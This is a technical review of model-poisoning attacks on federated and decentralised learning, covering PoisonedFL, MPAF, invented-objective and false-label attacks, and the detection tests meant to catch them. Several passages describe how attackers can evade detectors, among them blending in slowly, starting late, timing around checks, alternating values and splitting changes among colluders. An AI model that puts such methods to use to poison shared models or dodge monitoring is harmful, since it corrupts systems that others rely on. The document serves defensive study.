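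The experiments had 1,200 honest agents and 240 malicious ones, and a random tenth of them took part in each round. The table gives error rates on MNIST for PoisonedFL and three older attacks. In "Random", the malicious agents send very large random numbers. MPAF is the scaled-up attack from the previous section. In "Fang", the attacker sees every honest agent's message and tries to pull each round's result as far as possible from the honest result. *Trimmed mean* is a robust aggregation rule that discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging.

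| Attack | Error with plain averaging | Error with trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11% | 2.14% |
| Random | 90.02% | 3.02% |
| MPAF | 90.04% | 11.27% |
| Fang | 13.66% | 5.66% |
| PoisonedFL | 90.02% | 88.73% |

With plain averaging, pushing in a constant direction has no visible advantage over sending huge random numbers, which ruin the model just as thoroughly. A constant direction helps when a defence limits how much the malicious agents can achieve in a single round. Their small pushes then add up over thousands of rounds, whereas they would largely cancel if the direction kept changing.

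Measurements of how often the attacks changed direction support this explanation. With trimmed mean, MPAF reversed its push on more than 35% of the parameters from one round to the next. During roughly the first 1,000 rounds, Fang reversed only about 10%, and the global model had a high error rate. Later, Fang reversed more than 40%, and the model recovered.

PoisonedFL differs from the older attacks by pushing in a steady direction and by adapting the size of its push to avoid filters. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in the supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, a version with a fixed, very large push did about as much damage as the adaptive one under trimmed mean, the coordinatewise median and a limit on the length of each agent's update. A steady direction was enough against these three defences. Adapting the size mattered against defences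 that discard an agent's entire message, which were more effective against the fixed version than the adaptive one.

An attacker with a fixed false model gets this steadiness with almost no extra effort, because the pull on each parameter keeps the same sign until the global model reaches the false model, apart from the fluctuations of honest training. The constant-output attack may therefore be more persistent under a partial defence than the results for Random or MPAF suggest. The experiments do not test this directly, and 240 coordinated agents out of 1,440 have much more influence than one out of 20.

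The training settings also favoured the attacker. The 60,000 MNIST images were split among 1,200 honest agents, so each had about 50. Each agent made one pass through its images per round in batches of 32, which takes only two training steps. Honest agents that take hundreds of steps would counteract the attack more strongly. Training also lasted 6,000 rounds, far more than many small consortia would need.

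In tests on Fashion-MNIST, varying the share of agents taking part in each round from 1% to 100% made almost no difference to the attack's results. But even at 1%, a round had about 14 participants, of whom two or three were malicious on average. The tests therefore provide little evidence about a lone attacker that is absent from most rounds.

### Signs of a constant output in the error rates

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* describes many of the ruined models as nearly random guessing, but some of the error rates it reports fit a constant output better. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 per class, so a model that always predicts the same class has an error rate of exactly 90.00%. A model that guessed at random would also have an error rate near 90%, but it would be exactly 90.00% in only about one run in 75.

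The supplement lists PoisonedFL's results on CIFAR-10 for six random choices of direction. Four of the six runs ended at exactly 90.00% error under the limit on update length, and so did four of six under FLTrust, a defence that compares each update with one computed from a small trusted dataset. Eight such results in 12 runs would be extremely unlikely if the models were guessing at random.

Results on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset with 62 classes, also suggest that the attacked models always predicted one class. With plain averaging, the Random, MPAF and PoisonedFL attacks all produced an error rate of 95.17%, whereas random guessing would give 98.4%. The three rates would match if each model always predicted the same fairly common class. Counts of predictions by class would show whether this happened, but the published results include only error rates.

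For MPAF, the cause may be numerical overflow. Its malicious agents made up a sixth of the participants and multiplied the difference between the shared model and their chosen model by a million. Under plain averaging, each round would therefore multiply the distance between the two models by about 167,000. Within about eight rounds, a distance of 1 would grow past the largest number the usual 32-bit format can hold. After that, the scores may no longer be valid numbers, and a program may return the same class for every input.

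If this reading is correct, a federated model can end up always predicting the same class even if nobody chose that class. An operator who sees this should therefore first check the parameters for invalid or extremely large values, and should not treat the predicted class as evidence of what an attacker wanted.

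## When honest agents cannot tell that anything is wrong

Honest agents cannot detect an attacker that sends exactly what some honest agent might have sent. Whether such an attacker can still ruin the model depends on what the other agents know about honest losses and about how similar the agents' data are, and on whose messages they can see.

### An invented objective

Sundaram and Gharesifard consider agents whose losses may be any convex functions with bounded slopes. They prove that if an algorithm finds the joint optimum when all agents are honest, a single attacker can always bring all the agents to any value it chooses without being detected.

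The agents are learning one number, and the attacker wants it to be x̄. At x̄, the slopes of the honest agents' losses add up to S. The attacker invents a convex loss with slope −S at x̄ and follows the algorithm as an honest agent with that loss would. The slopes at x̄ now sum to zero, so x̄ minimises the sum of the losses, and the algorithm has to find it. An honest agent could have had the invented loss, so every message is the same as in some run without an attacker.

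For example, suppose that four honest agents each have the loss |x|, which is smallest at x = 0, and that the attacker wants x to be 10. The attacker pretends that its own loss is 5|x − 10|. Between 0 and 10, the four honest losses together rise by 4 per unit while the attacker's falls by 5, so the sum falls. Above 10, all five losses rise, so the sum is smallest at x = 10.

Unlike a stubborn agent, this attacker never breaks the protocol. Secure hardware that proves which program an agent ran would find nothing wrong.

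The weak point of the attack is the size of the slopes. The theorem requires them to be bounded, but the bound can be as large as the attacker needs. In the example, the invented loss has a slope of 5, while no honest loss has a slope above 1. If everyone knew that honest losses never have slopes above 1, a slope of 5 would reveal the attacker, and a slope within the limit could not outweigh four honest agents.

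### How labelled data limit the invention

Because a classifier's loss is computed from labelled examples, some of its slopes have a known bound. The following unpublished calculation estimates how much an attacker can still do within that bound.

One example's gradient for a class's output bias is the gap between the model's probability for that class and the correct answer (1 or 0), so neither the gradient nor its average over an agent's data can be larger than 1.

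Suppose that 19 honest agents have balanced data for ten digits, and that the global model gives 9 a probability of 0.999 for every image. Each honest agent's average gradient for the bias of 9 is then 0.999 − 0.1, or about 0.90, and the 19 gradients add up to about 17. To hold the model there with an invented objective, the attacker would need a gradient of −17, but the average gradient over a set of labelled examples can't exceed 1 in either direction. In this state, the most negative it can be is −0.001, when every example is labelled 9.

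Counting labels gives a similar answer. If the attacker has as much data as each other agent and relabels all of it as 9, the share of nines in the pooled data rises from 10% to 14.5% with 20 agents and to 28% with 5. At the optimum of the pooled loss, the gradients for the output bias for class 9 cancel, so the model's average probability for 9 equals this share. The output is far from constant because, with 20 agents, 95% of the pooled images of a 3 are still labeled 3, and a network that fits the data well will still predict 3 for them.

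These figures assume that the agents have equal weight. An attacker that supplies more than half of the examples, or successfully claims to, can make 9 the most common label for every kind of image. The figures also assume one training step per round, which makes federated averaging equivalent to gradient descent on the pooled loss. With hundreds of steps, each agent's parameters drift further towards values that fit its own data, and relabelling may have a larger effect.

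In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng and Li (2024) also treat false labels as a weaker threat than arbitrary messages. They prove that plain averaging withstands false labels better than robust aggregation rules do when the agents' data differ enough.

A coordinating node that knows the training settings can use the same bound to check the agents' updates. With plain gradient descent, for example, 240 steps of size 0.01 change an output bias by at most 2.4. An agent that returns a larger change did not train as prescribed, whatever its data. An attacker that stays within this limit and manipulates only the bias can raise the average probability of class 9 to about 15% with 20 agents or 35% with 5.

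The gradient for the last layer's weights has no such fixed bound. It is the gradient for the bias multiplied by the features of the input, so an agent that may use inputs of any size can produce gradients of any size. To prevent this, the operator has to check the labels and also enforce a valid range for the inputs, such as 0 to 1 for pixels.

### Attacks made only of data

False data can do much more harm than the calculation suggests if the training method gives an agent more influence as it adds examples. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, study *personalised* federated learning, in which each agent has its own model and all agents share a global one. Training minimises the agents' losses on their own data plus a penalty for the distance between each agent's model and the global model. If the penalty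 is the squared distance, the trained global model is the plain average of the agents' models.

In this setting, an attacker could either send false gradients or train honestly on false data. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the two are equally powerful in the sense that if some sequence of false gradients brings the global model to a target, some dataset brings it as close to that target as the attacker likes, and vice versa.

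The theorem has several assumptions:

- The losses are convex and the step size is constant.
- The false gradients settle down to a fixed value instead of changing forever.
- An agent with enough data that fit some preferred model will end up with a model close to it, whatever the other agents supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this *local PAC\* learning* and prove it for linear and logistic regression.

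The proof builds the dataset in two steps. Suppose the false gradients settle at a value g. The attacker first looks for a fixed model of its own that would pull on the global model as strongly as g does. It then uses that model to label many examples. By the third assumption, ordinary training on these examples produces almost exactly that model, which exerts the required pull.

This is consistent with the estimate for relabelled digits. Farhadkhani and colleagues sum the loss over an agent's examples instead of averaging it, so an agent with more data has more influence. With the squared penalty, an agent's pull on the global model also grows with distance, so the attacker can train a model far beyond its target and rely on averaging to bring the global model back to that target. The attacker loses the first advantage if all agents have equal weight, and the second if the penalty's pull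 has a maximum.

Giving more weight to larger datasets can make the global model more accurate. In one test, ten agents had ten clothing images each, an eleventh had 60,000, and 60% of the labels were random. The global linear model was 80% accurate with sums and 55% with averages. An operator who removes the weighting to limit attackers may therefore lose accuracy when honest agents have very different amounts of data.

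Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested the attack on MNIST with ten honest agents, each with 6,000 images. The attacker wanted the global model to mistake every digit for the next one, and needed only 2,000 false examples against 60,000 honest ones. It chose images for which its false model assigned about equal probability to all ten labels, since these show the boundaries between the classes most clearly. Many of them had pixel values outside the valid range. A version of the attack restricted to valid pixel values worked equally well but required far more data.

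The attacker in Sundaram and Gharesifard's theorem may know every agent's private loss, which a real participant does not. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that an attacker can largely do without this knowledge. The change in the global model from one round to the next, divided by the step size, gives the sum of all the gradients in that round. The attacker subtracts its own gradient and uses the remainder to predict what the others will send next. This *counter-gradient attack* provably reaches any target under the squared penalty, given convex, smooth losses and a small enough step size. In the MNIST test, it failed when the penalty was the unsquared distance, which limits each agent's influence on the global model.

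The equivalence theorem does not cover whole neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its outputs, so data cannot identify one preferred set of parameters. The theorem does apply if the agents train only the last layer and the attacker can produce inputs with the features it needs. That case matters here because changing the last layer is enough to create a constant output.

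Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, go further and attack non-convex neural networks. They start from a harmful gradient and reconstruct data points that would produce it. In a worst-case scenario, false points making up as little as 1% of the data reduced a network's accuracy to that of random guessing. This result makes it risky to assume that a small share of false data is harmless, although the attack did not aim for a constant output.

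An agent that attacks through its data can hand over the whole dataset and prove that it computed everything correctly, so an investigator has to judge the data itself. In content moderation, where people sincerely disagree about which posts are abusive, the attacker can always say that its labels reflect its views. Wrong labels are easier to identify for digits and heartbeats, because an expert can see, for example, that an image of a 3 is labeled 9. But the expert needs access to private data, so the federation has to arrange inspections at the agents' premises or secure hardware that checks input ranges and label counts before training.

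### How much agreement restores detection

An attacker's invented objective is convincing only if honest agents' objectives could plausibly differ as much from one another. *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (2020) later made this condition exact, proving that honest agents can find their joint optimum despite attackers if and only if their losses are sufficiently redundant. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) states this redundancy condition for up to f attackers among N agents, requiring any N − 2f honest agents to have the same optimum as all the honest agents together. With 20 agents and one attacker, any 18 of the 19 honest agents must have the same optimum as all 19.

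A case with five agents, at most one of them malicious, shows why this is necessary. Suppose that the optimum for agents 1 to 4 together is 0, and the optimum for agents 2 to 5 together is 1. The right answer is 0 if agent 5 is lying and 1 if agent 1 is lying, but no one can tell which from the losses alone. If agents 2, 3 and 4 already determine the optimum by themselves, the answer is the same in both cases.

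*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) describes this redundancy as easy to achieve when all agents learn from the same kind of data. But real datasets are noisy, so even agents with i.i.d. data have slightly different optima. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024) describes a weaker condition for such cases, in which how closely different groups of agents agree limits the accuracy of the result.

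Farhadkhani and colleagues derive a related limit for false data. Suppose 19 agents prefer a model with the value 0 and one prefers the value 1. The average of the honest agents' preferences is 0 if the odd one out is malicious, but 1/19 if it is honest and one of the 19 is malicious. An algorithm that is always right when the honest agents are unanimous has to return 0, so in the second case it misses by 1/19 of the distance between the honest agents' preferred models. In general, with F malicious agents among N, the unavoidable error is F/(N − F) of that distance, which is 5% for one attacker in 20, 25% for one in five and 67% for two in five.

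A small consortium whose members have very different data is the hardest to protect. It can protect itself better by measuring how much its members' results normally differ, for example by having each member train briefly from the same starting model before the real training begins. An attacker can distort its own result, so the estimate should come from members whose data someone has checked.

### Honest gradients that vanish at a constant output

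An attacker's false messages may not stand out. In 2019, Shalom and colleagues worked out when this happens for their blended attack on networks without a coordinating node. Suppose the attack has succeeded and all agents are close to the attacker's target, α. An honest agent i still trains, so in every round it moves its value by the step size η times its gradient at α. The attacker keeps sending α. Both add noise that fades over time.

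Agents that divide each other's changes by η will see the honest gradient in the honest agents' changes and not in the attacker's. That gradient is the only lasting difference between them. The attacker therefore escapes if

∇hᵢ(α) ≈ lim (εᵢ(t) − z(t)) / η(t),

where ∇hᵢ(α) is agent i's gradient at the target, εᵢ(t) is the noise left over from the network's convergence and z(t) is the attacker's own noise. If the noise fades faster than the step size, the right-hand side is zero, and the attacker escapes only if the honest gradients vanish at the target.

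With convex losses, a vanishing gradient means that the target is already an optimum for the honest agents, so the attack has not increased their loss on the data they have. But if most of their examples belong to the target class, a model that always predicts that class fits their data well and can still fail badly on the cases for which they need a classifier.

An honest agent can also use its own gradient to detect an attack, as Shalom and colleagues proposed in 2018. If all agents have i.i.d. data and there is no attack, an agent's gradient averages to zero over many training runs. The table shows what the agent would find if the global model gave the target class a probability of 99.9% for every input. The figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

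| Share of the target class in the agent's data | Average gradient for the target class's bias | Accuracy of the ruined model on the agent's data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced digits) | 0.90 | 10% |
| 58% (the "stop" pictures in the traffic-light data) | 0.42 | 58% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 100% | almost 0 | 100% |

An agent with balanced data can hardly miss the attack. If 95% of its examples belong to the target class, the gradient that signals the attack is only 0.05, which can get lost in ordinary variation. The share of the target class in random batches of 50 examples varies by about 3 percentage points, so the gradient is less than twice its usual fluctuation. If all of the agent's examples belong to the target class, it has no evidence of a problem, and its training pushes the model slightly further in the attacker's direction.

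The agent with 95% of its examples in the target class can recover the signal by looking at each class separately. If it has 600 examples, 30 of them belong to other classes, and the model gets all 30 wrong. The average gradient for the target class's bias over those examples is 0.999, no matter how few there are. An agent with only target-class examples cannot do this and needs examples of other classes from elsewhere. A small public dataset would be enough, and unlabelled inputs are sufficient to check whether the model's predictions ever vary.

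Whether an agent notices the problem also depends on which gradients it monitors. Suppose the false model is nearly blank, with last-layer weights close to zero and a large output bias for the target class. Training signals reach the earlier layers through the last layer's weights, so the earlier layers' gradients almost vanish. An agent that monitors only those layers, or averages over all parameters, may conclude that training has finished, even though the gradient for the output bias still shows the problem.

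If an attacker can choose its target class, picking the most common one makes honest agents less likely to notice the attack and makes their training correct the model less. Suppose a classifier has two classes, "normal" and "abnormal", and 95% of every agent's examples are normal. If the model always predicts "normal", one training step reduces the lead of the "normal" bias over the "abnormal" bias by only about a tenth of the step size, compared with the full step size for balanced digits. With 240 steps of size 0.01, honest training reduces the lead by 0.24 per round instead of 2.4. To hold a lead of 21 against 19 honest agents, the attacker needs a false model with a lead of about 26, compared with about 67 for balanced data.

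One-class agents also make it harder for a coordinating node to identify attackers by comparing messages. An honest hospital that treats only one disease keeps raising the bias for that disease, as an attacker with the same target would. A test that compares agents may flag the hospital as an attacker, or pass the attacker as another specialist. Each agent's label counts would help distinguish the two cases, but only if someone verifies them.

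### A slow or late start

Shalom and colleagues designed their blended attack to pass a test that Wu and colleagues had proposed, which compares each agent's first and last values. A stubborn agent's values barely change, while an honest agent's change a lot. An agent using the blended attack starts from honest values and ends at its target, so it passes.

Blending also keeps each step small. Suppose the share of honest training falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 1,000 rounds, and the false model has a lead of 67 for the target class. Blending then changes the attacker's message by at most 0.067 per round. After 100 rounds, though, the message contains 10% of the false model and can be 6.7 away from an honest one. Comparing each message with the same agent's previous one reveals only the small change. Detecting the larger difference requires comparing the message with those of other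 agents in the same round or with a much older one from the same agent.

The model can settle before it drifts towards the attacker's target, so an operator who stops checking once the error rate levels off would miss the attack. An operator who saves copies of earlier global models can run an old and a new one on the same inputs and see whether any class's share of the predictions has been rising.

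Weak attacks also take more evidence to detect. In 2018, Shalom and colleagues simulated networks of 50 to 500 agents in which the attacker pulled the result between 4 and 10 units away from the correct value. The closer the attacker's target was to the correct value, the more training runs an agent needed to recognise the attack reliably. Repeating the whole training is practical for a network of simple sensors but rarely for a neural network, so a federation has to collect its evidence over many rounds of a single run.

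In simulations from 2019, Shalom and colleagues varied the number of parameters from 1 to 7 and concluded that an attacker can succeed unnoticed more easily when there are more parameters. Such a small range is weak evidence about networks with a million parameters, but it gives no reason to expect detection to become easier in large models.

An attack that starts late is harder to deal with than one that starts slowly. While the mixing weight g(t) stays at 1, the agent is honest, so no test can find anything wrong. Its good record over the first 900 rounds gives no evidence of how it will behave in round 901. Checks therefore have to continue until the end of training and cover the final model before anyone uses it.

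The attacker should also not know when the checks take place. According to the 2024 slides by Shalom and colleagues, every detection method depends on the attacker knowing neither the method nor its timing. If the coordinating node tested every tenth round and the attacker knew it, the attacker could send honest parameters in those rounds and lose only a tenth of its opportunities. The node can prevent this by testing every round, or by choosing rounds at random and keeping the choice secret.

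### Attackers in the majority

Tests that compare agents treat the majority's behaviour as honest. Shalom and colleagues assume that every honest agent has mostly honest neighbours, and warn that an agent surrounded mainly by attackers is likely to trust those attackers.

Most of an honest agent's neighbours can be attackers even if attackers are rare overall. For that reason, Sundaram and Gharesifard distinguish between a limit on the total number of attackers and a limit on the number next to any one honest agent. In a network of 100 agents, three attackers are 3% of the total, but if an honest agent has five neighbours and all three attackers are among them, they are the majority.

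Agents in such networks also have trouble tracing an attack to its source. According to *Cybersecurity in Distributed and Fully-Decentralized Optimization* (2018), an agent that does not know the other agents' private objectives generally cannot tell whether a suspicious value from a neighbour is genuine, whether the neighbour falsified it, or whether the neighbour is honest and is passing on the effect of an attack further away.

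A coordinating node has fewer problems of this kind because it receives messages directly from every agent. Honest agents do pass on some of the damage, since they start each round from a global model that already contains it. But they all start from the same model, so this inherited damage is common to all their messages and cancels out when the node compares them.

In two common arrangements, attackers who are a minority of the federation can still outnumber the honest agents in a smaller group. Some federations have regional servers that combine the parameters of nearby agents. If there are ten regions of ten agents, six attackers in the same region control it, though they are only 6% of the federation. In other federations, the coordinating node picks a few agents at random for each round. Huang and colleagues' federation drew ten of its 100 agents per round, and 20 of the 100 were malicious.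 Malicious agents would outnumber honest ones in about one round in 250, and make up at least half of those drawn in about one in 40, so they would get many chances over thousands of rounds. Drawing more agents per round makes this much rarer, and the coordinating node can also compare an agent with everyone who took part in recent rounds.

If at least half of all agents are malicious, comparing agents with each other cannot show which ones are honest. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this with a symmetric example in which half of the agents prefer the value −1 and half prefer +1. Either half could be the honest one, and the messages are the same in both cases. Identifying the honest half requires outside information, such as a test set that the operator collected itself or a few agents that it has independent reasons to trust. The operator also needs outside information to verify identities,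 because if one person can register many agents, it cannot learn the number of independent participants by counting agents.

### Secure aggregation and added noise

Even a large honest majority helps little if nobody can see the individual messages. Secure aggregation hides them because model parameters can reveal something about the data behind them, as *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) explains. In a common design, every pair of agents agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its parameters and the other subtracts. Each message then looks random, but these numbers cancel in the sum, so the coordinating node can still compute the average.

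The coordinating node then cannot compare what each agent sent. If three agents send biases of 1, 1 and 19, it receives only the total, 21, which is the same as if all three had sent 7.

An attack can in principle still be detected from the average, but the signal is much weaker than in the individual messages. Suppose honest values of a parameter vary between agents with a standard deviation of 1, and one attacker among 20 agents sends a value 5 higher than the others. Among the individual messages, that value stands out by 5 standard deviations. The average rises by only 0.25, and its own standard deviation is about 0.22, so the shift is barely larger than normal variation. Even if the honest agents notice the shift, they cannot tell from it which agent caused it.

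Splitting the agents into groups and revealing one sum per group recovers part of the information. With five groups of four, the same attacker raises its group's average by 1.25, which is 2.5 standard deviations. If the groups change at random every round, the attacker is the one agent whose groups keep deviating. Regrouping reduces privacy somewhat, because an agent's parameters change little between rounds late in training, and the coordinating node could combine enough different sums to work out the individual values.

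Cryptography can also enforce some rules without revealing the parameters. An agent can attach a proof that none of its changes exceeds a fixed limit, and the coordinating node can reject messages without a valid proof. Like any limit on the size of changes, this does not stop an attacker who makes small changes over many rounds.

Some federations protect privacy by having agents add random noise to their parameters, with or without secure aggregation. A master's thesis, *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning*, combines theoretical bounds with experiments on several attacks. It finds that both noise and the masking used in secure aggregation obscure the quantities detectors rely on, so detectors raise more false alarms and miss more attackers. Averaging over many rounds can offset some of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker's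 values are consistently 0.5 too high, the shift can't be detected from a single round, but the average over 100 rounds has a standard deviation of only 0.1, which is one-fifth of the shift.

Neither method hides the global model from the agents. An honest agent with examples from several classes can still measure its own gradients and errors, and with balanced digits it will find the same 0.90. A federation that uses secure aggregation therefore depends on such agents to detect the attack. Because they cannot identify the attacker, the federation needs a way for them to report a problem and have the coordinating node halt training.

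## Choosing a test that compares agents

Before the federated detector, researchers devised several tests for peer networks, where each honest agent has to identify attackers from the values its neighbours send. A coordinating node can adapt these tests by treating all N agents as one neighbourhood. The tests measure different things, so the choice between them depends on the attacker and on the honest agents' data.

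### First and last values

Gentz and colleagues introduced the oldest of these tests for gossip averaging, and in 2018 Wu and colleagues extended it to networks that also train. The network repeats the whole algorithm K times, with new data and new starting values each time. For every neighbour j, an agent then works out how far j's values moved on average:

score(j) = (1/(Kd)) Σₖ Σₚ [last value − first value],

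where the sums run over the K runs and the d parameters. The 2018 version leaves out the division by d, but its error bounds need it, and Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Insider Attacks in Distributed Projected Subgradient Algorithms*, include it.

A stubborn agent's values barely change, so its score is close to 0. If honest agents' values start at 0.5 on average and the attack moves them to a target that averages 0, their scores are about −0.5.

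The agent first checks whether its neighbours' scores differ from one another by more than a threshold. It looks for an attacker only if they do, and then flags every neighbour whose score is within ε of zero. Without the first check, the agent would have flagged every neighbour in Wu and colleagues' simulations even when there was no attacker. The correct answer in those simulations had the same average as the honest starting values, so every score would have been close to zero.

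For the second step, Wu and colleagues prove that the chances of error fall exponentially with K × d. Let Δ be the average gap between the target and the honest starting values. For ε between 0 and Δ,

- false-alarm probability ≤ exp(−Kd(Δ − ε)² / (2(σ_T² + σ_H²))),
- probability of missing the attacker ≤ 2 exp(−Kdε² / (2σ_Z²)).

Here σ_T² is the variance of the target between runs, σ_H² is that of the honest starting values, and σ_Z² is that of the noise in the attacker's first message. In the simulations, Δ was 0.5 and the variances were 1/12, 1/12 and 1/3. With ε = 0.25 and Kd = 10, the bounds are 15% for a false alarm and 78% for a miss. With Kd = 100, the false-alarm bound drops to less than one in 100 million and the miss bound to about 0.02%.

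The simulated network had eight honest agents, one stubborn agent and two parameters. The test became reliable when the number of runs times the number of parameters (K × d) reached about 100, for example with 50 runs and both parameters. Gentz and colleagues also needed about 100 runs for gossip averaging with a single number. They found that their bounds for the first step were too loose to be useful at that scale, but the formulas for the second step nearly matched the simulations.

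Gentz and colleagues also considered a stubborn attacker that knows the threshold and picks the largest shift it can make at a given risk of detection. They estimate that this shift shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so quadrupling the number of runs halves it.

The blended attack has no such limit. The attacker starts from honest values and the whole network agrees at the end, so the attacker's average change equals an honest agent's, whatever the target. Extra runs do not help because there is no average difference to detect.

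### The gap added up over a whole run

Gentz and colleagues proposed a second test that also uses the rounds between the first and the last. In each round, the agent subtracts the neighbourhood average from a neighbour's value, and it adds up these differences over the run. An attacker that keeps pulling in one direction builds up a large total. With 25 runs and the best thresholds, this test classified all nodes correctly with 87% probability, compared with 63% for the test that uses only the first and last values of all neighbours.

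The summed gap also reveals attackers that are not direct neighbours, because the attack affects agents closer to the attacker sooner. This makes it harder to tell which agent is responsible. The summed-gap test also became less accurate at identifying attackers when the network had several of them, while the accuracy of the first-and-last test did not depend on their number.

In 2021, Wu and colleagues replaced the fixed thresholds with small neural networks that take the neighbours' scores as input. This version could completely separate the attacker from the honest neighbours in their nine-agent network when it used the summed gap and two runs. The neural networks had learned from tens of thousands of labelled simulated examples, in which every attacker was stubborn from the start. A federation has no comparable collection of attacks on its own model.

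Shalom and colleagues described the blended attack as invisible to every earlier detector, but their argument covers only the comparison of first and last values. While a blended attacker is pulling the network along, its messages are closer to the target than those of honest agents, and this gap should show up in the sum. It is not known whether the gap would be large enough to detect, but a simple simulation could answer that. Label skew would also make detection harder, because an honest agent with unusual data builds up a gap too.

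### An agent's own gradient

The gradient test that Shalom and colleagues proposed in 2018 ignores the neighbours. Once run k has settled at the value θᵢ(k), agent i computes the gradient of its own loss hᵢ there and averages over the runs:

dᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ ∇hᵢ(θᵢ(k)).

It raises the alarm if dᵢ is further from zero than a threshold.

The proof starts with a network that has no attacker. It settles at the value that minimises the sum of the losses, where the agents' gradients add up to zero. If the agents' data are i.i.d., their gradients are the same on average, so each agent's average gradient must be zero. An attack moves the final value away from the optimum, so the average gradient is no longer zero.

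An agent cannot tell from its own gradient who is responsible, because the gradient depends only on that agent's data and the final model, which is the same whichever agent caused the damage.

In the simulations with targets 4 to 10 units from the correct value, each agent held a single noisy measurement, and Shalom and colleagues counted false alarms at a detection probability of 90%. They also simulated a three-parameter model, using targets 1, 2 and 3 units away and a detection probability of 99%. Stronger attacks again took fewer runs to detect, and a single run was enough to detect a very strong one. The distances in the two simulations are not comparable, because their effect depends on how noisy the measurements are.

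As a rough rule, an attack half as strong needs about four times as many runs, because the random part of dᵢ shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, while for weak attacks the gradient grows in proportion to the distance from the optimum.

Agents in a real federation have less need to repeat the whole training than the simulated agents did. Each simulated agent needed many runs because it had only one measurement per run. A hospital with 600 recordings can average its gradient over all of them in a single run, preferably using recordings it kept out of training. More recordings also help it detect weaker attacks.

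However, the agent has to repeat the measurement. In Shalom and colleagues' example of a blended attack, the gradient stayed below the threshold when the network first settled and crossed it only later, as the model drifted towards the target. Label skew can cause false alarms, because the best shared model is not necessarily the best for each agent's data. The agent could allow for this by recording its usual gradient during a period it trusts, if there is one.

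### Neighbours' changes in a single run

To name the attacker without repeating the training, Shalom and colleagues turned back to the neighbours in 2019. After the network has settled, agent i computes three quantities for each neighbour j:

1. The length of j's latest change, divided by the step size η(t): uᵢⱼ(t) = ‖θⱼ(t + 1) − θⱼ(t)‖ / η(t).
2. The difference from the other neighbours: Uᵢⱼ(t) = uᵢⱼ(t) − median of uᵢₗ(t) over all neighbours l except j.
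3. The absolute value of the average of Uᵢⱼ(t) over a window of ΔT rounds.

If the last number exceeds a threshold, agent i treats agent j as an attacker. The federated version by Shalom and colleagues uses the largest entry instead of the length and doesn't divide by the step size.

Suppose five neighbours have u values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 0.1, and the last one is the attacker. The median of the other four is 1.05, so the attacker's U is −0.95. The honest neighbour with 1.2 has a U of +0.25. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the attacker. The median keeps attackers from moving the baseline far only if they are a minority, so every neighbourhood needs an honest majority.

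Shalom and colleagues simulated random networks of 50, 100 and 500 agents, and tested the method against five attackers with a common target. Each honest agent checked its neighbours periodically and ignored any suspicious one for a set time. It then retested that neighbour with a stricter threshold, and either readmitted it or kept ignoring it. In their example with three parameters, the honest agents found all five attackers and converged to the correct value. The longer 2022 version of the paper proves exponential bounds on the false-alarm and detection probabilities, also assuming i.i.d. data.

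Averaging over more rounds removes noise that changes from round to round, but not the effect of lasting differences between the agents' data. The simulated loss made this effect unusually small. For one parameter, the gradient's size is |tanh((x − θ)/(2σ))|/σ, where x is the agent's measurement and σ is the scale of the noise. This can't exceed 1/σ, and if the target is far from all the measurements, every honest agent's gradient is close to that limit. The honest agents' gradients are then almost identical, so an attacker stands out more than it would among hospitals with different patients.

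An attacker that knows the formula can also imitate an honest agent. The length of a change does not depend on its direction, so the attacker can alternate between two values that lie on either side of its target and differ by one typical honest change. This difference shrinks with the step size, so the network still converges to the target. This trick follows from the formula and is not a published attack.

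### Which change to measure in a federation

A coordinating node should not use the first line of the formula unchanged. After a federation has settled, an honest agent receives nearly the same global model in every round and returns nearly the same parameters, so the difference between two successive messages is close to zero even if the agent's gradient is large. Shalom and colleagues' derivation misses this because it omits the gradient step that the earlier message already contains. The connections in their simulated networks changed at random, which could keep the honest values moving. A coordinating node that averages the same agents in every round lacks this source of variation.

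The server can instead measure how far each agent's parameters have moved from the global model it sent out. If all agents have equal weight, these changes add up to zero once the global model has stopped moving. A lone attacker's change must therefore be as large as all the honest changes combined, and in the opposite direction. In the one-parameter estimate with 20 agents and r = 0.9, each honest agent changes the parameter by about −0.034 and the attacker changes it by +0.655.

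Alternating around the target does not hide this difference. If the attacker sends a smaller change, the honest agents pull the model back. The attacker can stay hidden only if the honest changes are close to zero or vary so much that a large change is not unusual. Colluding attackers can also split the required change. With 5 attackers among 20 agents, each needs a change only three times the size of an honest one.

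### Do more parameters make detection easier?

Wu and colleagues found in 2018 that detection improves as the number of parameters grows, while Shalom and colleagues found in 2019 that it gets worse. The two results have different causes, and neither applies directly to a network with a million parameters.

In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, the target differed from the honest starting values by the same average amount and in the same direction for every parameter, so each parameter gave another measurement of the same gap. In the 2021 simulations, one run with two parameters gave the same performance as two runs with one parameter each.

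The advantage disappears if the attacker changes only a few parameters, because the average then divides the gap by d. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel. For example, a false model that raises the bias for class 9 by 18.9 and lowers the other nine biases by 2.1 each gives class 9 a lead of 21, but the sum of the biases stays the same, so a test that adds up all the parameters cannot detect the change.

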